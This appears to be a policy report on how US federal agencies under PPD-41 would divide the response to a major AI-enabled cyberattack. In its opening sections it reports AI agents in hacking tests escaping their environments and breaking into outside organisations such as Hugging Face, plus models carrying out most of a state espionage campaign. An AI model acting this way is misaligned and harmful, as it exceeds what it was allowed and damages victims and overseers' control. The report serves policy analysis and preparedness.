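# Federal Lead-Agency Arrangements for a Major AI-Enabled Cyberattack

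## What a major AI-enabled cyberattack is and who would respond

The United States government divides its response to a major cyberattack among law enforcement, civilian, intelligence and military agencies. The basic division dates from July 2016, when President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). Attackers did the hacking themselves then, but they have since begun handing much of the work to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026, two American companies found that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems without any attacker directing them. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, uses software tools and takes many steps with little human input. These events raise the questions of which agency would take charge of what in a major AI-enabled cyberattack, and whether intelligence and military bodies would gain lasting oversight of the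 companies that build the models as a result.

A cyberattack, in the broad sense incident responders use, is an operation that enters, disrupts or damages computer systems, or takes data from them, without the owner's permission. Military lawyers often reserve the word for operations that cause injury or physical damage, which would exclude espionage. An attack is AI-enabled when a model does a large share of the work of finding flaws, breaking in or moving through networks. Using a chatbot to polish a phishing email does not meet this definition. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), most cases were of that kind until recently, with Google's analysts mainly seeing adversaries use AI to speed up work that people still directed. In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack to run from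 start to finish without a human in the loop. The data Google recovered suggested the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

"Large share" has no set percentage threshold, and many attacks combine human and AI work. For example, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Taiwan's government had found that the hackers behind a July 2026 campaign combined manual work with AI agents.

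"Major" can be defined using PPD-41, which applies its full coordination procedures to a "significant cyber incident", one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The test depends only on harm, so it applies whether a person or an AI model carried out the attack. Most AI-enabled attacks on record are data thefts. An attack that shuts down hospitals or power across several states is still a projection from those cases.

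Where the model runs largely determines who holds the evidence and who can cut off the attacker. On that basis, the known cases fall into three groups: misuse of a hosted model, attacks with an open-weight model, and escaped agents.

### Misuse of a hosted model

Most users reach an advanced model through its developer's service, sending requests over the internet to computers the developer controls. An attacker who does the same leaves requests in the developer's records and depends on an account the developer can close.

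The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while the human operators chose targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in. Anthropic's accompanying plain-language summary puts the human share at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours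 and its operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic found the campaign when the sustained activity eventually triggered its own monitoring. Over the next ten days, its staff banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The company could see only what passed through Claude, and it found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Claude's output often overstated its findings and sometimes included credentials that did not work. Anthropic at the time considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but Google reported one a year later.

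### Attacks with an open-weight model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Anyone can then download the model, run it on private hardware and remove its safety training. The developer cannot cut off that user's access and has no record of what the model did.

In November 2026 the security company Acronis described a lone operator based in Taiwan who had built a network of 12 AI agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* counted hundreds of targeted organisations in eleven countries, including banks, universities, military systems and government emergency services. Acronis confirmed that the operator had breached universities and emergency services providers and stolen medical and personal data. The operator had first tried commercial models, which helped to build infrastructure but refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Locally run models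 without such refusals carried out the attacks, but less well. They made frequent mistakes and skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope.

States use open models too. Google found that a group whose targeting matches China's interests had attacked American academic, medical and military research institutions, Gizmodo reported. The group ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which avoided the trail a commercial model would have left.

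For now, the strongest open models trail the best closed ones. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

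An attack that uses an open-weight model can still leave records with a company. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a Chinese-speaking hacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets and relied mainly on DeepSeek, a model with downloadable weights. The hacker used DeepSeek's own online service, so records of the requests would be held by a company in China. The attacks that DeepSeek ran autonomously all failed, and the confirmed thefts, from three organisations, came from manual work. A single operation can also leave such records for only some of its activity. The automated attack that Google reported in November used both frontier models and locally hosted ones.

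### Escaped agents

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, usually with some safeguards switched off and in an environment that is supposed to be sealed. An escaped agent is one that gets out of such a test and enters outside systems, though nobody intended an attack.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Its first account named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They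 also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and used accounts on four other services. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reported that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or its software supply chain. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

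The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covered 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful code that a model had published ran on 15 real computers. OpenAI's models had defeated the barriers around them, whereas Anthropic's reached outside systems through an internet connection that the company and its testing partner had left open by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in test sessions that the July review had missed, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*.

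### What AI changes for responders

AI makes attacks faster. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes a case from Google's research in which a suspected criminal broke into a cloud environment in the second quarter of 2026, then used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. A federal coordination meeting called for the next morning would have started after the theft was over.

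Defenders also have less time to patch. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in August 2026. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. Attackers can also use a model to work out from a patch where the flaw was, so releasing a patch no longer ends the danger. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the October 21 release of patches for two flaws in the web programming language PHP, though Otto noted that most did not work.

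One operator can now target hundreds of organisations at once, as the Taiwanese case shows. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued in its newsletter that parallel attacks make wastewater plants far more worthwhile targets. The newsletter also cited an August 2026 Bloomberg report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers with AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Agencies that plan for one large victim with its own security staff might instead have to help many small ones.

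The largest change is in where the evidence is found. Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out within two days and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing the source. It learned this only when OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face had gone public, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In the Anthropic cases, the two organisations that the company reached had noticed nothing. The Record noted that Anthropic reconstructed those break-ins from its own logs of the agents' actions. An investigator who examined only the victims' computers would probably not have solved any of these cases.

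A developer can have evidence of a problem without recognizing what it shows. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents accessing the internet against the rules, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realize how extensive the problem was. Automated attacks can also be careless. Google's analysts found that the new tools are faster but less stealthy and leave conspicuous traces, and the hacker Unit 42 tracked was discovered because an agent exposed the entire working directory to the internet.

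Safety restrictions that an attacker avoids may hinder responders who use AI. Hugging Face fell back on a Chinese model for its defence because the safety restrictions on American models got in the way, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026).

### The agencies

PPD-41 assigns the lead roles to three federal agencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), acting for the Justice Department, investigates the attack and tries to identify and disrupt the attackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims contain the damage and protects others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) assembles and shares what the intelligence agencies know.

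Several other agencies would have a role. Each critical infrastructure sector has a sector risk management agency, a federal department that works with it, such as the Department of Energy for the power grid. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, military command or classified work. Cyber Command conducts the military's cyber operations and defends its networks. The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the civilian unit that tests AI models.

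### Claude Mythos Preview and the change in Washington

The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Its attitude shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the results included thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations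 would join. People still had to write, test and install a repair for each flaw.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then-Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives three days after the announcement, and the administration met Anthropic's chief executive on April 17 (GZERO Media, *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*). Companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). A source told Axios that a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test AI models used in government predated Mythos, so the model may have hastened a change already under way.

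The shift had limits. President Trump rejected a draft executive order that would have had developers show the government new models 90 days before release. The version issued on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days and kept early access voluntary, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* said the episode showed clearly that AI developers, not the federal government, were setting the pace in both technology and policy.

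### Statutes, executive orders and presidential directives

An agency's powers, and how long they last, depend on the kind of legal instrument that grants them. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. It can create an agency, provide money and impose duties on private companies. Courts can strike a statute down, but otherwise only another statute can repeal it. A statute's requirements may still take years to come into effect. For example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies to report attacks to CISA only once the agency's final rule is in force.

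An executive order is a signed and published instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its authority comes from the Constitution or from powers Congress has already granted, so it cannot override a statute, and it binds a private company only where the law already gives the president that power. Any president can revoke one with a signature. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on the first day of his new term, and Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* noted that many of the ideas under discussion after Mythos had been in Biden's order.

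PPD-41 is a presidential directive. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2000 that such directives have the same legal effect as executive orders. Directives usually come from the National Security Council, however, and the president need not publish them, so one can change without the public learning of it. PPD-41 is public. Obama signed it six months before leaving office, and it remained in effect afterward because a directive stands until a president withdraws or replaces it. A president could quickly change how it divides responsibilities among agencies, but the FBI's power to investigate and CISA's power to help victims would remain because they rest on statutes.

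## How Presidential Policy Directive 41 names lead agencies, and how it has worked

PPD-41 sets general principles for the federal response to any cyber incident, in government or private systems. It assigns lead agencies and a coordinating group only for significant incidents, so its effect depends heavily on which incidents officials consider significant.

### Where "significant" begins

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or PPD-41, defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that jeopardises, or is about to jeopardise, systems or the information in them. The definition can include a vulnerability that someone could exploit, so officials need not wait for a break-in. Some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found arguably met this definition before anyone had exploited them.

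An incident is significant under PPD-41 when it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to one of the national interests the directive lists. Because the harm need only be likely, the government can act before it occurs. Related incidents can also qualify as a group, even if none would qualify alone. If an AI system broke into 300 small water utilities, the campaign could count as one significant incident, provided someone noticed the connection. The test depends only on harm, so it also covers an escaped AI agent.

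The directive contains no scale for measuring harm. According to Carlton Fields' *Cyber Update*, a law firm's client note, the White House released one separately as a single page called the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. The version below combines the definitions in CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which the Department of Homeland Security wrote before CISA existed, with the colours Matthews described in November 2026 in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

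| Level | Colour | Name | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Baseline | An unconfirmed or insignificant event |
| 1 | Green | Low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Yellow | Medium | May affect one of these interests |
| 3 | Orange | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of them |
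| 4 | Red | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on one of them other than public confidence |
| 5 | Black | Emergency | An imminent threat to infrastructure services on a wide scale, the stability of the government or American lives |

A "significant cyber incident" begins at level 3, although the scale uses the word "significant" only at level 4. The wording changes from "may" at level 2 to "likely" at level 3, so officials would have to judge probability early, with poor information.

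On the facts reported, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks closer to level 2 than level 3. If OpenAI's models had altered files that thousands of other companies download, the case for level 3 or above would have been much stronger.

Under the 2016 plan, the three federal cyber centres that lead the response jointly assess an incident's severity. A draft revision, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), would have the agencies in a White House group agree on the rating, with the National Security Council (NSC) settling disagreements. The draft describes the severity scale as a qualitative baseline for discussion, and several sectors have written their own versions. An attack on a federal agency that meets the threshold for a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act is automatically significant under PPD-41.

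### The three lead agencies and the victim

PPD-41 divides the federal response into three "lines of effort", which run at the same time.

Threat response means pursuing the attacker. It covers investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, attributing the attack, linking related incidents, finding more victims and disrupting the operation. The Justice Department leads this work through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, which the FBI hosts and which includes more than 20 law enforcement, intelligence and military agencies. The directive's stated reason for this choice is that a significant incident will often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state attacker.

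The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which is technical help. Responders help the victim limit the damage, look for other organisations with the same weakness and assess whether the incident could spread through a sector or region. In 2016 the department acted through its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, whose work CISA has since taken over.

ODNI leads intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. The centre is meant to bring together what the agencies know, identify gaps and help develop ways to weaken the adversary. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it would fold the centre's main functions into other parts of the office, so the unit PPD-41 names may no longer do this work.

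These lines of effort overlap, since both the FBI and CISA may talk to the victim, offer guidance and share what they learn. Their priorities can also conflict. An investigator may want to leave an intruder's access in place for a while to watch it, or to copy a server before anyone touches it, while the hospital that owns the server wants it running again. PPD-41 directs responders to balance investigative needs against public safety and a quick return to normal operations, but it does not rank them. Watching an AI agent that can move through a network in minutes would carry more risk than watching an intruder did in 2016.

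A fourth line of effort is the victim's own response, which includes keeping the business going, managing legal liability, notifying customers and dealing with the press. When the victim is a federal agency, it runs this line itself. When the victim is a private company, the government typically has no role, though the sector risk management agency assesses how the disruption affects the sector. Federal responders also generally defer to the victim on telling other companies and the public. If a significant federal interest calls for a public statement, the responders are supposed to coordinate it with the victim as far as possible.

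This arrangement has no obvious place for the developer of an AI model used in an attack. The developer may not be a victim, and PPD-41 assigns no role to a supplier of the attacker's tools, even one that holds evidence. The 2016 plan does allow the coordinating group to bring in "ICT enablers", information and communications technology companies whose products underpin the internet, because they are often best placed to share information and help with a large response. An AI developer could fit that description, but the plan makes all private participation voluntary.

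The first agency to learn of an incident must quickly notify the others, so a developer that called the FBI would, in principle, also reach CISA and ODNI.

### What a lead agency may direct

Under PPD-41, a lead agency coordinates but gains no new legal power. Every agency keeps its existing authorities, along with operational control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. The FBI cannot use its lead role to order Cyber Command to disable a server or CISA to withhold a warning. Being a lead agency also does not let the FBI or CISA give orders to a private company. The FBI still needs whatever legal process the evidence requires, and CISA generally still needs the victim's consent to work on its network.

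A lead agency convenes and coordinates the agencies working on its line of effort, keeps the other leads informed, deals with the victim and recommends extra resources to the White House. This can matter a good deal because it settles who calls meetings and whose staff a victim should expect to hear from. The role does little to resolve a disagreement between two agencies that have their own powers.

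### The Cyber Response Group and the Cyber UCG

Disagreements go to the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee under the NSC that sets policy for significant incidents. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* lists its usual participants, including the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ODNI, the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), NSA and the Secret Service. The group resolves disputes, considers options, plans public messages and sends the hardest questions to more senior NSC committees. CAISI, which was created later, has no seat of its own, but its parent, the Commerce Department, does.

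Day-to-day coordination falls to a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG), which the government sets up for one incident and then closes. It can come into being in three ways:

- The Cyber Response Group, or the NSC committee of cabinet secretaries or of their deputies, orders it.
- Two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group request it.
- A significant incident affects infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as capable of causing catastrophic regional or national harm if attacked.

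The third route is mandatory. The second is easy to use, and the agencies making the request don't have to be ones that would lead the response. For example, NSA and the Treasury could together request a group for an attack on banks, although neither would have a lead role.

The FBI, CISA and ODNI normally sit on the group, along with the sector risk management agency for each affected sector. An attack on hospitals and the power grid would therefore bring in the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Energy. Other agencies, state governments, foreign partners and companies may join if needed. Under the 2016 plan, company representatives would be senior enough to set priorities and commit their organisation's resources.

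The group sets common priorities, plans the response and recovery, shares information among its members and keeps public statements consistent. If the attack has physical effects, such as a blackout, it forms a combined group with whoever is managing those effects under the general disaster plan. It must also protect intelligence sources, investigations, personal privacy and sensitive company information. A developer in the group might therefore hand over its logs but hear little about what the intelligence agencies concluded from them.

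The group may not change any agency's authority, leadership or chain of command. It cannot order a company to shut down a model or a utility to disconnect a plant. If a member has the legal power to give such an order, that member decides whether to use it.

PPD-41 also requires each agency that regularly participates in the Cyber Response Group to prepare "enhanced coordination procedures", a plan for adding staff, space and dedicated leadership when an incident exceeds the agency's normal capacity. A Cyber UCG dissolves when threat and asset response no longer need those procedures, or when one agency can manage the rest of the response with its own powers and resources. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days. The annex does not require the government to publish the report.

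### Military, intelligence and civilian government networks

The lead agencies change when the victim is part of the government. The Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the military's networks. CISA's 2024 draft assigns that work to Cyber Command. The Director of National Intelligence leads the response on the intelligence agencies' shared networks through a dedicated security coordination centre. The FBI and CISA support these responses if asked.

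Civilian agencies keep considerable control over their own systems even when other agencies lead the response to an attack. The White House Office of Management and Budget oversees their security policy, and they report incidents to Homeland Security. But if an attack affects only one agency's operations, that agency manages the recovery and decides when to restart a system. If an attack affects several agencies or services to the public, the agency that owns the system still decides, and the Office of Management and Budget and the lead agencies can only give it a joint written recommendation.

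A single campaign could therefore have several sets of lead agencies. If an AI agent used the same stolen credentials to enter the networks of a defence contractor, the Department of Energy and the military, the FBI would lead the threat response for the first two and the Pentagon for the third. PPD-41 gives the coordinating groups the task of matching evidence across the three intrusions, but no authority over the networks.

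### The response plan and its unfinished update

A 2014 statute requires Homeland Security to write, update and exercise plans for cyber incidents that threaten critical infrastructure. PPD-41 set a 180-day deadline for a national plan, which led to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016. The plan explains how the three lines of effort fit together and how states and companies can take part. It is a strategic framework and does not give step-by-step instructions for a response.

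The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for an update to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, and CISA released a draft for public comment in December 2024. The draft names CISA as the lead for asset response and would apply the plan from severity level 2, one level below "significant". Starting earlier could help in a fast attack, since agencies would already be working together when the rating rose.

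The draft also divides incident response into a detection phase and a response phase, and sets out who makes the main decisions in each. In the detection phase, CISA may convene companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, before any Cyber UCG exists. The draft covers the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which Congress created after PPD-41. If other resources are likely to fall short, the Secretary of Homeland Security can open the fund by declaring a significant incident in consultation with the National Cyber Director. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

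No final version of the draft appears to exist. The comment period closed on February 14, 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, and in November 2026 Matthews still described only the 2016 plan and the draft. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported on November 10 that CISA had given its staff guidance on major risks and the agency's ability to respond. That guidance is internal and cannot settle what other agencies or companies should do.

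Several large operators, including AT&T, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, stopped waiting and founded the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. Geller (2026) wrote in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that some operators of essential services were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. The alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, the kind of event the unfinished plan is meant to cover.

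### What PPD-41 predates

The federal government has reorganized its cyber agencies since 2016. Congress created CISA in November 2018 out of an existing Homeland Security directorate. Earlier that year, the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, whose holder was to chair the Cyber Response Group. The annex allows for "an equivalent successor", so the group could continue, but who chairs it now depends on how each president organizes the NSC staff.

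PPD-41 does not mention the National Cyber Director, an office Congress created more than four years later in a defence act that became law on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto. The statute makes the director responsible for leading the coordination of the federal response to cyberattacks of significant consequence, but bars the director from directing or interfering with criminal investigations, military operations or intelligence activities. PPD-41 assigns policy coordination to an NSC committee. A president could not use PPD-41 to take away the director's role, because that role rests on a statute. But the two texts leave open who would chair the first meeting, and CISA's 2024 draft lists the Cyber Response Group's lead only as the Executive Office of the President, which contains both the NSC staff and the director's office.

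The office is also changing directors. On November 19, 2026, *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that the director, Sean Cairncross, was stepping down and wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Cairncross had overseen the administration's cyber strategy and helped rethink its approach to AI security after powerful new models appeared. He lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026).

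Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had become acting cyber director. Hours before the news of Cairncross's exit, Michael LoSapio, the president's nominee to run CISA, had put his confirmation in serious doubt at a hearing. As of November 20, 2026, neither the White House cyber office nor CISA, the lead agency for asset response, had a Senate-confirmed head.

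PPD-41 also predates AI that can carry out an attack. Its harm test does not need to change for such attacks, but its procedures were written for incidents in which people have time to consult and the important evidence lies with the victim or the intelligence agencies. None of the federal bodies it names is responsible for obtaining a developer's records of what a model did or for judging what the model might do next.

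Before the Trump administration released its cyber strategy on March 6, 2026, PYMNTS cited a Nextgov/FCW report that the White House would review and possibly revise PPD-41, along with a classified directive on authorising cyber operations and a memorandum on protecting critical infrastructure. Each of the strategy's six pillars mirrored earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). No amendment or replacement of PPD-41 had become public by December 5, 2026, so on the public record the 2016 division of roles still stands.

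### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and about 18,000 customers received it. The hackers then targeted a much smaller number for further intrusion. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020, roughly nine months after the first malicious updates went out, while investigating a theft of its hacking tools.

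FireEye and SolarWinds disclosed the compromise on December 13. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software the same day, under its existing authority. Three days later, the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced they had formed a Cyber UCG under PPD-41, with NSA in support. The most urgent federal order came before the group existed, as the design of PPD-41 allows.

On January 5, 2021, the four agencies said that the hackers were probably Russian. By February, the White House had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to exploit, and in April it formally named the Russian service. The group gave the agencies a common account of a campaign that had reached many of them at once and a shared public position on who was responsible, but it did not find the attack or stop it early.

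### Microsoft Exchange, 2021

The government formed a second group while the first was still working. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft disclosed that Chinese hackers were exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, email software that organisations run on their own machines. Other hackers soon began exploiting the flaws too. Press reports estimated 30,000 or more American victims, many of them small businesses and local governments with few security staff.

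The FBI, CISA and ODNI again formed the core of the group, with support from NSA, and for the first time the White House invited private companies to take part. Officials said the companies' participation sped up Microsoft's work on a tool that let a small organisation protect its server with one click. By March 22 the White House counted fewer than 10,000 vulnerable servers in the United States, down from more than 120,000 at the peak. That count left out patched servers, which could still contain back doors from earlier break-ins. The FBI later obtained a court order to remove some of these back doors.

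The White House stood down both groups on April 19, 2021, citing progress in patching and a fall in the number of victims. The Exchange response is the closest precedent for an AI-enabled attack on thousands of small organisations. It worked best where one company could write a fix that worked for nearly every victim. A single fix would not stop an AI agent that used a different weakness at each target.

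The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined both responses in a January 2022 report. The agencies told its auditors that working with companies had made their efforts more efficient and that a central forum had improved coordination. They also said that sharing information among themselves was often slow and difficult. Investigators could collect only limited evidence, because agencies had preserved their data to differing degrees.

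Weaknesses in log-keeping persisted. The Office of Management and Budget set new requirements for keeping network logs in August 2021, but in December 2023 GAO found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had not fully met them. A coordinating group cannot recover logs that nobody kept. It would face the same problem if an AI developer deleted its records of a model's activity before investigators knew to request them.

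### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

On May 7, 2021, eighteen days after the two groups closed, criminals used ransomware called DarkSide to lock business computers at Colonial Pipeline. As a precaution, the company shut down its 5,500-mile pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. Drivers soon emptied filling stations across the Southeast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began restarting the line on May 12.

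The White House coordinated this response itself. It assembled an interagency group and put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal effort, though under PPD-41 Energy would ordinarily have joined the FBI, CISA and ODNI as the sector's representative. The choice made sense for the problem the public could see, which was petrol supply. Within days the government had relaxed limits on truck drivers' hours, fuel standards and shipping rules to move petrol by other routes. None of those measures fell under threat response, asset response or intelligence support.

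CISA had a marginal role in the response. Its acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators on May 11 that Colonial had not contacted the agency, which had learned of the attack from the FBI. He doubted that the company would have called if the FBI had not brought CISA in. The FBI had fulfilled its duty to notify other agencies, but Colonial had evidently not seen CISA as the place to go for help. When Wales testified, CISA was still waiting for technical details that it could use to warn other companies.

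Colonial may be a better guide than SolarWinds to who would take charge if an AI-enabled attack caused power outages or fuel shortages. PPD-41 provides for a combined group to handle physical effects, but a president under public pressure can put the response under the White House or a single department instead. The Colonial response ran outside the usual structure, but the attack still led to mandatory security rules for pipelines.

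### Salt Typhoon, 2024

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American telephone and internet companies. Its hackers stole call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-authorised wiretaps. The press reported the intrusions in the autumn of 2024, and the White House convened a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) that October. The FBI and CISA issued joint public statements about the investigation.

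The number of known victims kept growing after the group formed. The White House knew of eight affected American telecommunications companies in early December 2024 and nine by the end of the month. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached 80 countries and at least 200 American organisations. Some of the increase came from better investigation of old intrusions, so the hackers were not necessarily still spreading at that rate.

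Getting the hackers out proved harder than identifying them. On December 3, 2024, about two months into the coordinated response, a senior CISA official said it was impossible to predict when the companies would fully evict the hackers. At about the same time, CISA, NSA, the FBI and allied agencies published advice on securing telecommunications networks. The networks belonged to private companies, which had to find and replace compromised equipment themselves. A Cyber UCG could give them intelligence and advice but had no power to make them act faster.

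In the SolarWinds case, the Cyber UCG formed within three days of disclosure. That was quick for government, but it would be too slow to stop an operation like the six-hour credential theft that Google described in 2026. In such a case, a Cyber UCG would mostly help afterwards, by finding other victims, agreeing on attribution and limiting the use of what the attacker took.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

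In May 2021, after SolarWinds, President Biden issued an executive order creating the Cyber Safety Review Board to learn from such incidents more systematically. The board was a panel of federal officials and private experts, loosely modelled on the body that investigates plane crashes. The order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to convene it after any significant incident that led to a Cyber UCG. The board could not compel witnesses or documents, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

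The Cyber Safety Review Board's record was mixed. The executive order that created it made SolarWinds the subject of its first review, but the board examined a flaw in the widely used Log4j software instead and never published a SolarWinds report. It was more forceful in 2024, when it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its hosted email service. Microsoft cooperated, and the review gave the public a detailed account of the company's failures.

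The board had begun to examine Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed its members on January 20, 2025, under an order that ended all memberships on Homeland Security advisory committees. The board never finished the review. PPD-41 still requires a report within 30 days after a Cyber UCG closes, but that report goes to the Cyber Response Group, whose members include the agencies that ran the response.

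## How the FBI and the intelligence agencies would trace the attacker

The FBI can start work long before anyone forms a Cyber UCG. Agents may open a case the day a victim calls or an AI developer reports that a customer seems to be hacking. They then follow mostly ordinary criminal procedure. The main new feature is that the developer may hold the best evidence, and a 1986 statute governs how agents can obtain it.

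### Opening the case and saving the evidence

Cases usually begin with a call to a field office or a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, the FBI can open a preliminary investigation on the basis of an allegation, but it needs an articulable factual basis, such as logs that show an intrusion, to open a full one. It can use wiretaps and search premises only in a full investigation.

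FBI agents can start investigating before they know whether the attacker is a criminal or a spy. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 describes the bureau as the only intelligence agency with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats inside the country. Other agencies may already know the attacker, so the case team checks with the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force. If the CIA has been secretly watching a server that is attacking a hospital, the FBI should learn this from the task force before seizing the server.

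Agents first try to save the evidence that will disappear soonest. They ask the victim to copy the memory of running machines before anyone restarts them, make exact images of disks, and stop old network logs from being overwritten. The victim can hand over its own data without a warrant. It can also let the FBI watch the intruder on its network, because federal wiretap law has an exception for computer trespassers.

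Tracing the attacker depends on victims reporting early. At the end of November 2026, the FBI launched Countershift, a campaign against AI-driven attacks that officials called a "whole-of-government effort", according to *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026). The campaign runs for 90 days in all 55 field offices. "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others," said Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026).

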